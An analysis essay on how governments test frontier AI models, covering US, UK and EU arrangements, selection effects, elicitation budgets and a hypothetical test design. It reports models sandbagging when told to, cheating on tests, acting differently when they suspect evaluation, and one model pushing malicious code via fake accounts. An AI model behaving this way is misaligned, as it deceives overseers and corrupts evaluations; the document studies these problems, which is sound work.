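Governments test frontier models mainly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Face recognition vendors gain customers from a good score in NIST's test. A high score on a hacking test may also impress customers, but it can lead to restrictions, so a frontier developer has less reason than a face recognition vendor to submit its most capable version.

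### The American agreements

The US programme began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor at NIST, access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies, and a spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

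CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The center's published model tests carry the earlier name.

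Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many models the developers withheld. The May notice mentions no minimum testing period, no duty to submit every major model and no rule on what CAISI may publish. It also doesn't require the tested version to match the one that later goes on sale.

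NIST publishes every result from its face recognition test but has published reports on far fewer than 40 frontier models. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published a test of a Chinese model the following month, so either the pause was short or it did not apply to Chinese models. The Commerce Department also deleted its announcement of the May agreements, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, but NIST's notice is still online.

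### Developers outside the agreements

Neither announcement includes Meta or Nvidia, which are both developing frontier models. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Meta took part in a White House meeting about testing in August, but it is unclear whether Meta has since signed an agreement with CAISI. The announcements also include no Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or Alibaba, the maker of Qwen.

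CAISI can download and test many Chinese models without their developers' cooperation, but it cannot test an unreleased Meta model without Meta's help. Government purchasing might give Meta a reason to cooperate. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of models that federal agencies are considering buying. As in face recognition, this incentive would not affect a developer that doesn't want to sell to the government.

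### The voluntary framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second route to testing, aimed at models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design it. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
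2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development falls into this category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The third step is access up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, who may receive it well before the public. Press accounts often shorten this to "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer two days and still be within the order's terms. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence or approval before release.

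The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers only closed models (those whose weights outsiders cannot download) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that the companies in the talks were essentially working from memory, and that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released.

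Secrecy can produce a selection effect. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). The volunteers would then tend to be large companies with good contacts in Washington, and testing could easily miss a new developer with a dangerous model.

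In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the framework and related records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. A developer outside the talks therefore still had no official text to read before deciding whether to take part.

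### Two interventions and the charge of licensing

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The directive barred "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. In theory Americans could keep using the models, but the public lost access until 1 July.

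OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when, at the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

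Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, calls the result a licensing system in practice. He makes the case in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare, and in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He argues that although no single step created a licence, the government had shown that it could remove a model from the market, and the next developer waited for its approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, made a similar criticism, telling Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

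The events of June only partly support the charge. Anthropic had had a testing agreement since 2024, so the export controls were not a simple penalty for refusing to be tested. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the controls to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and argued that they followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which makes it hard to separate safety concerns from retaliation. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. There appears to be no public case of a developer suffering for declining a government test.

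But a developer only has to think that refusal might be expensive. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19. Suppose a company can accept a 13-day delay or refuse and run a risk p of a 19-day shutdown. If a day of shutdown costs k times as much as a day of delay, then it should accept when:

p × 19 × k > 13

If a day of delay costs the company as much as a day of shutdown, it should accept testing only if it puts the risk of a shutdown above 68%. A day of shutdown probably costs more, because customers have already built products on the model. If it costs five times as much, a risk of 14% is enough. Both thresholds assume that accepting testing removes the risk of a shutdown. If it only halves the risk, both thresholds double. The first then exceeds 100%, so at equal costs no risk would be high enough to justify the delay.

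OpenAI's agreement therefore does not show that it would have agreed without the threat. Such pressure could make the tests more complete by bringing in reluctant American developers, but it also strengthens their incentive to make a model look less capable, since a model below the NSA's threshold falls outside the framework.

### Testing Chinese models without consent

Because the framework excludes open models, it also leaves out the leading Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

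CAISI can test a model without its developer's agreement if the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have been published. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, so the developer cannot decline the test or prepare a special version for it. CAISI examined DeepSeek's models in 2025, and that November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, 2026).

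Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appears to be the newest Chinese model with a published assessment. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested its hacking abilities in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, to measure how far a model gets towards taking control of the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

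| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it wanted | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the best at hacking among models with downloadable weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack.

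### Was the comparison like for like?

The gap on ExploitBench is too large to be luck. If the 41 tasks are independent, a model that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, but that is far below the American average of 49%. The count of completed network attacks is weaker evidence. Two equally good models that completed seven attacks in 20 attempts between them would show a split at least as uneven as six to one about 6% of the time. The average number of steps uses more of the data and supports the same conclusion.

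The testers turned off the system-level safeguards that the American models have in their public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore compares the models at their most capable, which is what a government needs to know if it fears that someone might steal a model or bypass its safeguards. It doesn't compare what a criminal could get from each model with an ordinary account. For example, if an American model completed 65% of attacks without safeguards, and its safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, it would complete 6.5% for an ordinary user, less than Kimi K3's 10%.

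The selection of tests was uneven too. CAISI and UK AISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. They published the first results on 23 July, a week after the model's release but before the 27 July deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. It seems, then, that they could not yet run the model on their own computers, which is the main advantage of an open model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes later testing by Irregular, a security company, which ran its own copy of the model through three sets of tests and found strong performance on the bounded technical tasks.

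Kimi K3's overall score for hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of attack. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

A model that solves 20% of tasks has odds of 1 to 4. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times those odds, 10 to 4, and solves 71%. CAISI used only one test for Kimi K3, so it gives the model a wider margin of error. But that margin cannot fully account for performance on kinds of attack CAISI did not try. For example, a model that is poor at exploiting browsers may be better at moving through a network.

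The results are good evidence that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at these two tasks in July 2026. They are weaker evidence about hacking in general, and poor evidence of which model is more dangerous to the public. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so the scores don't show how any model would do against a well-guarded company.

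Selection also occurs when CAISI decides what to publish. Its remit includes assessing the state of international competition, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, greeted its 2025 DeepSeek report with the words "American AI dominates", according to NIST. A government that publishes the weaknesses of its rivals' models but keeps most results on its own companies' models private gives readers a selected picture, even if each report is accurate.

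### Britain's voluntary access

UK AISI also needs developers' consent to test unreleased models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed government testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had not yet given the institute such access.

The institute has not always named the models it tests. In May 2024 it published results for five publicly available models under aliases such as Red and Purple. Later that year it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both institutes published reports that named the models. The Kimi K3 assessment also named the model, and its developer had no say in that.

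American policy could now restrict British access. The June directive, read literally, would have barred UK AISI's foreign staff from using Mythos and Fable without an exemption. It is also unclear whether any foreign government counts as a "trusted partner" under the new framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Britain did not respond when asked and the European Union declined to comment.

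### The European Union's legal power

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement. It can do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the developer has supplied are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

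The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 to evaluate one. Even if it has not, the power may make developers more willing to supply documents, since the Commission can request access to the model itself if the documents are insufficient.

Compulsion would bring in missing developers better than either voluntary system, and it extends to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. But the EU AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, and the duties the Commission enforces apply mainly to models already on the European market. A developer can also delay a European launch, so the Commission may see a new model later than CAISI does. To get the most from its access, the Commission also needs staff who can run difficult tests.

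The next table compares the arrangements. None of them lets a tester insist on seeing an unreleased model, choose the version and publish the result.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the model | Version | Timing | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The developer | What the developer supplies, often with fewer safeguards | Before and after release | A small number of reports |
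| 2026 US framework | The developer volunteers it and the NSA decides whether it qualifies | Unknown | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Neither the framework nor the classified tests |
| CAISI tests of Chinese models | CAISI | The released weights or a hosted service | After release | Reports that name the model |
| UK AISI | The developer if the model is unreleased, otherwise UK AISI | What the developer supplies, or the public version | Before and after release | Some reports with names and some with aliases |
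| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission can demand access, including to source code | Mainly after the model enters the EU market | No general duty to publish results |

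## Whether the tested model behaves like the deployed one

A face-matching library normally gives the same two photographs the same similarity score every time, and NIST's validation step relies on this. A frontier model may answer the same question differently each time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Its behaviour also depends on settings that the developer, the tester and the customer can each change.

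| Setting | What it is | How a test can differ from use |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A saved version of the model at one point in its training | The developer goes on training the model after the test |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request | The tester gives none, but a company tells the model to act as its sales assistant |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters that block them | The developer switches the filters off for the test |
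| Tools | Software the model can operate, such as a web browser | Customers connect tools that the tester did not have |
| Computing budget | How much text the model may process while working on a task | A customer pays for more, or less, than the tester allowed |
| Updates | Changes after release | The product keeps its name |

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The newer one completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also completed "Cooling Tower", a second exercise that no model had completed before, in three of ten. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower and was equally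 good, all three successes would go to the newer one by chance about 11% of the time, so luck may have played a part. But both checkpoints had the same name, and anyone who read only the first results would have thought Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower.

The computing budget can even reverse a ranking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how consistently models answer easy questions. With the most reasoning allowed, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra 83.4%. With little reasoning, the newer model lost at least 18 points and the older one only 2.5, so the older model led by more than six points. A customer who chose the newer model for its top score but ran it with little reasoning would have got the less reliable of the two.

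By the time the same researchers began their evaluation, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was passing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They left Gemini 3.5 Flash out, but a tester who had not noticed the change would have published the successor's scores under the old name.

Testers cannot try every combination. Two checkpoints, three system prompts, safeguards on or off, three sets of tools and four budgets make 144 versions of one model, and making ten attempts with each would require running every task 1,440 times.

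### Testing without safeguards

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is standard for such tests because a refusal would hide what the model can do, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes.

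*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, said that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they had examined. The time they needed to find a general way round the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. A model's score when tested without safeguards is therefore a fair guide to what a skilled attacker could get from it after a day's work.

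Whether an ordinary user could get dangerous help from a model depends on how often its safeguards fail and how long the user keeps trying. If the safeguards stop nine dangerous requests in ten, a user tries 20 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance is much lower if the developer closes the account after three blocked requests. Testers can learn how well these protections work only by attacking the released product with its safeguards on.

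A version with its filters off may still refuse some requests because of its training, so a tester who doesn't count refusals separately could mistake them for inability. The developer can train the model further to stop it refusing, but the resulting model may also behave differently in other ways. Such differences matter less for tests of ability than for tests of conduct. UK AISI distinguishes evaluations of what models can do from the harder task of finding out whether they will misbehave when they have the opportunity. The second task requires a version as close as possible to the one people will use.

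### Who gains from a low score

A developer looking for customers gains if a test overstates its model's abilities, but one hoping to stay below the NSA's threshold for hacking ability gains if a test understates them. Low scores also help a developer argue that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than Anthropic believes. This is evidence that Anthropic has an incentive to score low, but it doesn't suggest that the company acted on that incentive.

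A developer that wanted a low score could submit an early checkpoint, leave out its best tools or give the testers only a few days, all without falsifying anything. The model itself could also underperform deliberately. UK AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when told to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), so a tester has good reason to ask for the full system prompt.

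### How a small budget hides ability

Scores can also be too low even when everyone is honest. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. If elicitation is weak, the model fails tasks it could have completed.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, measured the effect of the computing budget. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens (short pieces of text) than testers usually allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and could submit new answers to replace their earlier ones.

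| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
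| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are similar in size, but the second needed a much bigger increase in budget. To compare them:

gain per tenfold increase = total gain / log₁₀(new budget / old budget)

This gives a gain of 11.7 points for FrontierMath and about 6.3 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the software tests rose little, probably because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores rose by almost nothing even though the usual budget was tiny, so a larger budget does not always help.

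The most important result on dangerous abilities comes from 71 hacking challenges that UK AISI had already run on ten models. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, and every model was still improving when it reached that limit, so the scores are a minimum estimate of what these models could do. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets. A government that tested with the same small budget every year could therefore miss much of the progress, and might clear a model that would exceed its danger threshold with more computing.

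The study's scoring could err in the other direction, because a model could submit up to 999 answers and received credit if any was right. This is a form of best-of-N selection within a single attempt. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it.

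Feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but a patient who asks about a symptom usually can't tell which of several answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

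### Models that suspect a test

A face-matching library cannot detect whether it is being tested, but frontier models often remark that a task looks like a test. In a UK AISI test described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This figure means little without the false alarm rate, which is how often the model identifies real work as a possible test. If that rate is 90%, the model can hardly distinguish tests from use, and its behavior in tests may be a good guide to its behavior in deployment. If the rate is only 5%, the tests mainly show how the model behaves when it identifies a possible test.

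Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases and the model never misbehaves. By the rule for clean results, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour in such tests is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the cases, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean cases are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down, as Anthropic described the test awareness of an earlier model, Mythos 5, as "not always verbalized".

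Other measurements give lower figures because they count different things. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted only transcripts in which signals inside the model linked its suspicion to a specific choice, and reported 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three of its other recent models. This measure does not show whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

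A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or worse if it decides that the people in the task are simulated and nobody will come to harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding this. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes a real task for a simulation could do real damage.

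UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, better training and greater awareness of being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that behaved differently in tests, so investigators could eventually find it, but nobody wrote such an instruction for these models. The 96% figure does not show that the models behave worse in use, but it makes their good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a model that did not suspect it was being tested.

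### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, measures another gap between tests and use. Most benchmarks measure how often a model is right on one try, but a company that automates a task needs the model to be right every time.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same simple skill, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools or a system prompt. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

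consistency on one question = (ways to choose 4 from c) / (ways to choose 4 from 6)

A model that answers a question correctly on all six tries scores 100% on it, and one that answers correctly on five scores 5/15, or 33%. The score for a group is the product of its four questions' scores. A model that answers three questions correctly on every try and gets the fourth wrong once therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% but a consistency score of 33%.

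The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and their consistency scores averaged 86%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given a consistency score of about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92.4% because it failed repeatedly on the same few questions. Customers can cope with repeated failures more easily because they can learn which tasks not to give the model.

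Safeguards made Claude Opus 5.5 refuse to answer even these harmless questions in 1.6% of cases, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. The choice of panel could also have affected the ranking. The final panel had three models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, so OpenAI's newer models, which took three of the top four places, faced fewer questions chosen because their predecessors had got them wrong. People are not perfectly consistent either. Individual volunteers got 91% of the exam's original questions right, but they were not asked the same question six times.

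Whether consistency matters depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital needs a model that is right every time, but a criminal may need only one success in many attempts. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore report how often a model succeeds at least once across repeated attempts.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to measure directly how AI systems' performance on benchmarks differs from their performance in use, through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, as saying "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient".

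*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models to the pilot. Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal around the user's dietary needs, and planning a trip. The tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, an application that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private or dangerous information.

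NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing:

1. In model testing, an engineer sent scripted prompts to check that the application did what its developer claimed.
2. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules.
3. In field testing, people used it for the task as they normally would.

There were 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, who also filled in questionnaires. Experts then annotated the conversations. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents risk scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

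| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against ranking the applications, because each had a different task and the scores have no margins of error. Comparing the test methods is more useful. Scripted prompts made the meal planner look much riskier than it seemed to the people who used it, and the television guide look safer.

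Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users of the meal planner may have missed faults that the experts noticed, that the model may have performed poorly on scripted prompts, or that the prompts may have been unlike real requests. The first explanation can't account for the whole gap, because experts who judged the field conversations gave the meal planner 3.56, still far below 6.30.

The prompts published in NIST (2025) make the other two explanations plausible. The meal planner had eight prompts, nearly all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One was a question about whether the ingredients shouldn't include cheese, which makes little sense unless the model can see an earlier recipe. The other two tasks had only five and three prompts. With so few, one odd question can change a score a lot. The experts' scores for the field conversations were much closer together, between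 3.06 and 3.58.

The pilot's overall score for an application is its worst score across the three levels, so the meal planner's 6.30 depends entirely on those eight prompts. The rule is cautious, but a developer can still benefit if its application happens to get an easy script.

Even the field tests took place in NIST's own test environment, with instructions for each task, so in face recognition terms they were scenario tests. They covered only applications that organisations had chosen to submit. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run similar evaluations.

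### Where the comparison with face recognition breaks down

Scoring a model's answer often takes human judgment, whereas a computer can score millions of photo comparisons automatically because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. In 741 cases, annotators in the ARIA pilot considered whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of those cases they could not tell.

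Frontier tests are also much harder to repeat than face searches. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones. A score of six successes in ten attempts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so if two equally good versions were tested this way, the higher score would be about nine points too high on average. Luck can therefore change the order of two models much more easily in frontier tests than in NIST's large tests.

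More attempts make the measured success rate of a model more accurate, but only for the tools and budget that the tester used. Somebody with better tools might succeed where the tester failed, so a test can establish that a model is able to carry out an attack but not that it is unable to.

Unlike a face-matching library, an AI model can look for the answers to a test. UK AISI has caught models trying to cheat on its tests, so testers have to check how a model reached its result before treating the score as a measure of ability.

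## Designing a more representative test of frontier models

A government tester has to take eight steps to get a result that describes the models people actually use. A hypothetical programme illustrates what each step changes.

Suppose the tester wants to know how often frontier models give useful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to make a nerve agent. Eight developers, A to H, sell frontier models. A to F each submit one, and G and H decline. The tester sends each submitted model 400 dangerous requests. A's model answers 2% of them, B's and C's 3%, D's 4%, E's 5% and F's 1%. The average is 3.0%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 3.7%, and the tester announces that frontier models answer 3% of dangerous requests.

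Every developer counts equally here. The intervals assume that the models' errors are independent, but every model receives the same requests, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

### Step 1: List every model

A tester can define its population by computing power, capability or use. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This threshold is simple to check against a developer's records, but it leaves out smaller models that learned the same dangerous skills with less computation. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act of July 2026 would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks. This definition targets the danger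 more directly, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is covered.

For most purposes, the tester should list every model that has many users or scores close to the leaders on public tests. A model should stay on the list even if its developer declines to take part or retires it. When three more companies signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reported that every major American frontier lab now took part. That is true only if Meta does not count as one. Chatbot Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly retired 205 of its 243 public models.

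In the invented programme, no model has scored above 20%, so the tester assumes that G and H would score between 0% and 20%. The average for all eight developers is then between 2.3% and 7.3%.

### Step 2: Get the developer's version and the public one

The developer's version lets the tester start before release and switch off safeguards, while an ordinary account gives the tester the same system customers use. A tester that has the resources to test only one should choose the ordinary account if its question is about risk to the public. If it can test both, it should do so and publish the difference in results.

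The tester should open several accounts under names that the developer will not connect with the test, if the law allows a public body to do so. A developer may close an account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests. Closing accounts also protects the public, so the tester should record how many requests each account sent before the developer closed it.

G sells to anyone, and its public service answers 9% of the requests. H sells only to large companies, under a contract that forbids testing, so the tester learns nothing about it. The average now lies between 3.4% and 5.9%.

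### Step 3: Record the version and test again

Some services change weekly, so a full retest after every update would exhaust most budgets, while an annual test would miss most changes. A reasonable compromise is a full test at release and after each major update, plus a monthly run of 50 of the requests to catch unannounced changes. The tester should record with each result the date, the model's exact name, the system prompt, tools, safeguards and computing budget, and a checksum of the model files if it has them.

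Someone has to decide which updates are major. The FRONTIER Act, a bill Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require a public report on each "new or substantially modified" frontier model (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A developer could call a change insubstantial. The tester could use the monthly check to dispute that, but only if the change were large.

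D loosened its filter just before release because trial customers complained that it blocked harmless questions. The released version answers 12% of dangerous requests, three times the rate of the version it submitted. That raises the average for all eight to between 4.4% and 6.9%. In a monthly check of 50 requests, the same change would raise the number answered from two to about six.

### Step 4: Limit attempts and report all of them

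If the tester allows only one attempt, a software fault could ruin a good model's score, but with unlimited attempts developers can pick their luckiest result. Three versions per developer, the cap that Singh and colleagues suggested for Chatbot Arena, is a sensible limit if the tester announces it in advance and publishes every score.

The invented programme had no limit on practice runs. F tried five versions and entered the one with the lowest score. The five versions answered 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 of the 400 requests. Five equally good versions could easily differ that much by chance, so their average of 2% is a better estimate for F than the 1% scored by the version it entered. Using 2% for F changes the range to 4.5% to 7.0%.

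A developer's private, in-house attempts can also inflate the score if it has kept the tester's requests from an earlier round. The tester can ask for a signed count of the versions tried. It can also ask for each version's answers to individual requests, because the correction to the score depends on how similar the versions are. In Yang and Chen's worked examples, 27 related versions required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

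### Step 5: Renew the test items

A developer can keep the requests sent to its hosted service, so a set of test requests stays secret only until it is first used there. Publishing the whole set would let outsiders check the work, but developers could then openly train on it. It is usually best to write new requests for each round's main result, repeat about 100 old ones for comparison, and publish retired requests that are not themselves dangerous.

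The hypothetical tester had used the same 400 requests the year before. On 400 new ones of similar difficulty, A answers 3% instead of 2%, and B and C each answer 5% instead of 3%. The other models' rates don't change. The average is now between 5.1% and 7.6%.

### Step 6: Make a comparable effort with every model

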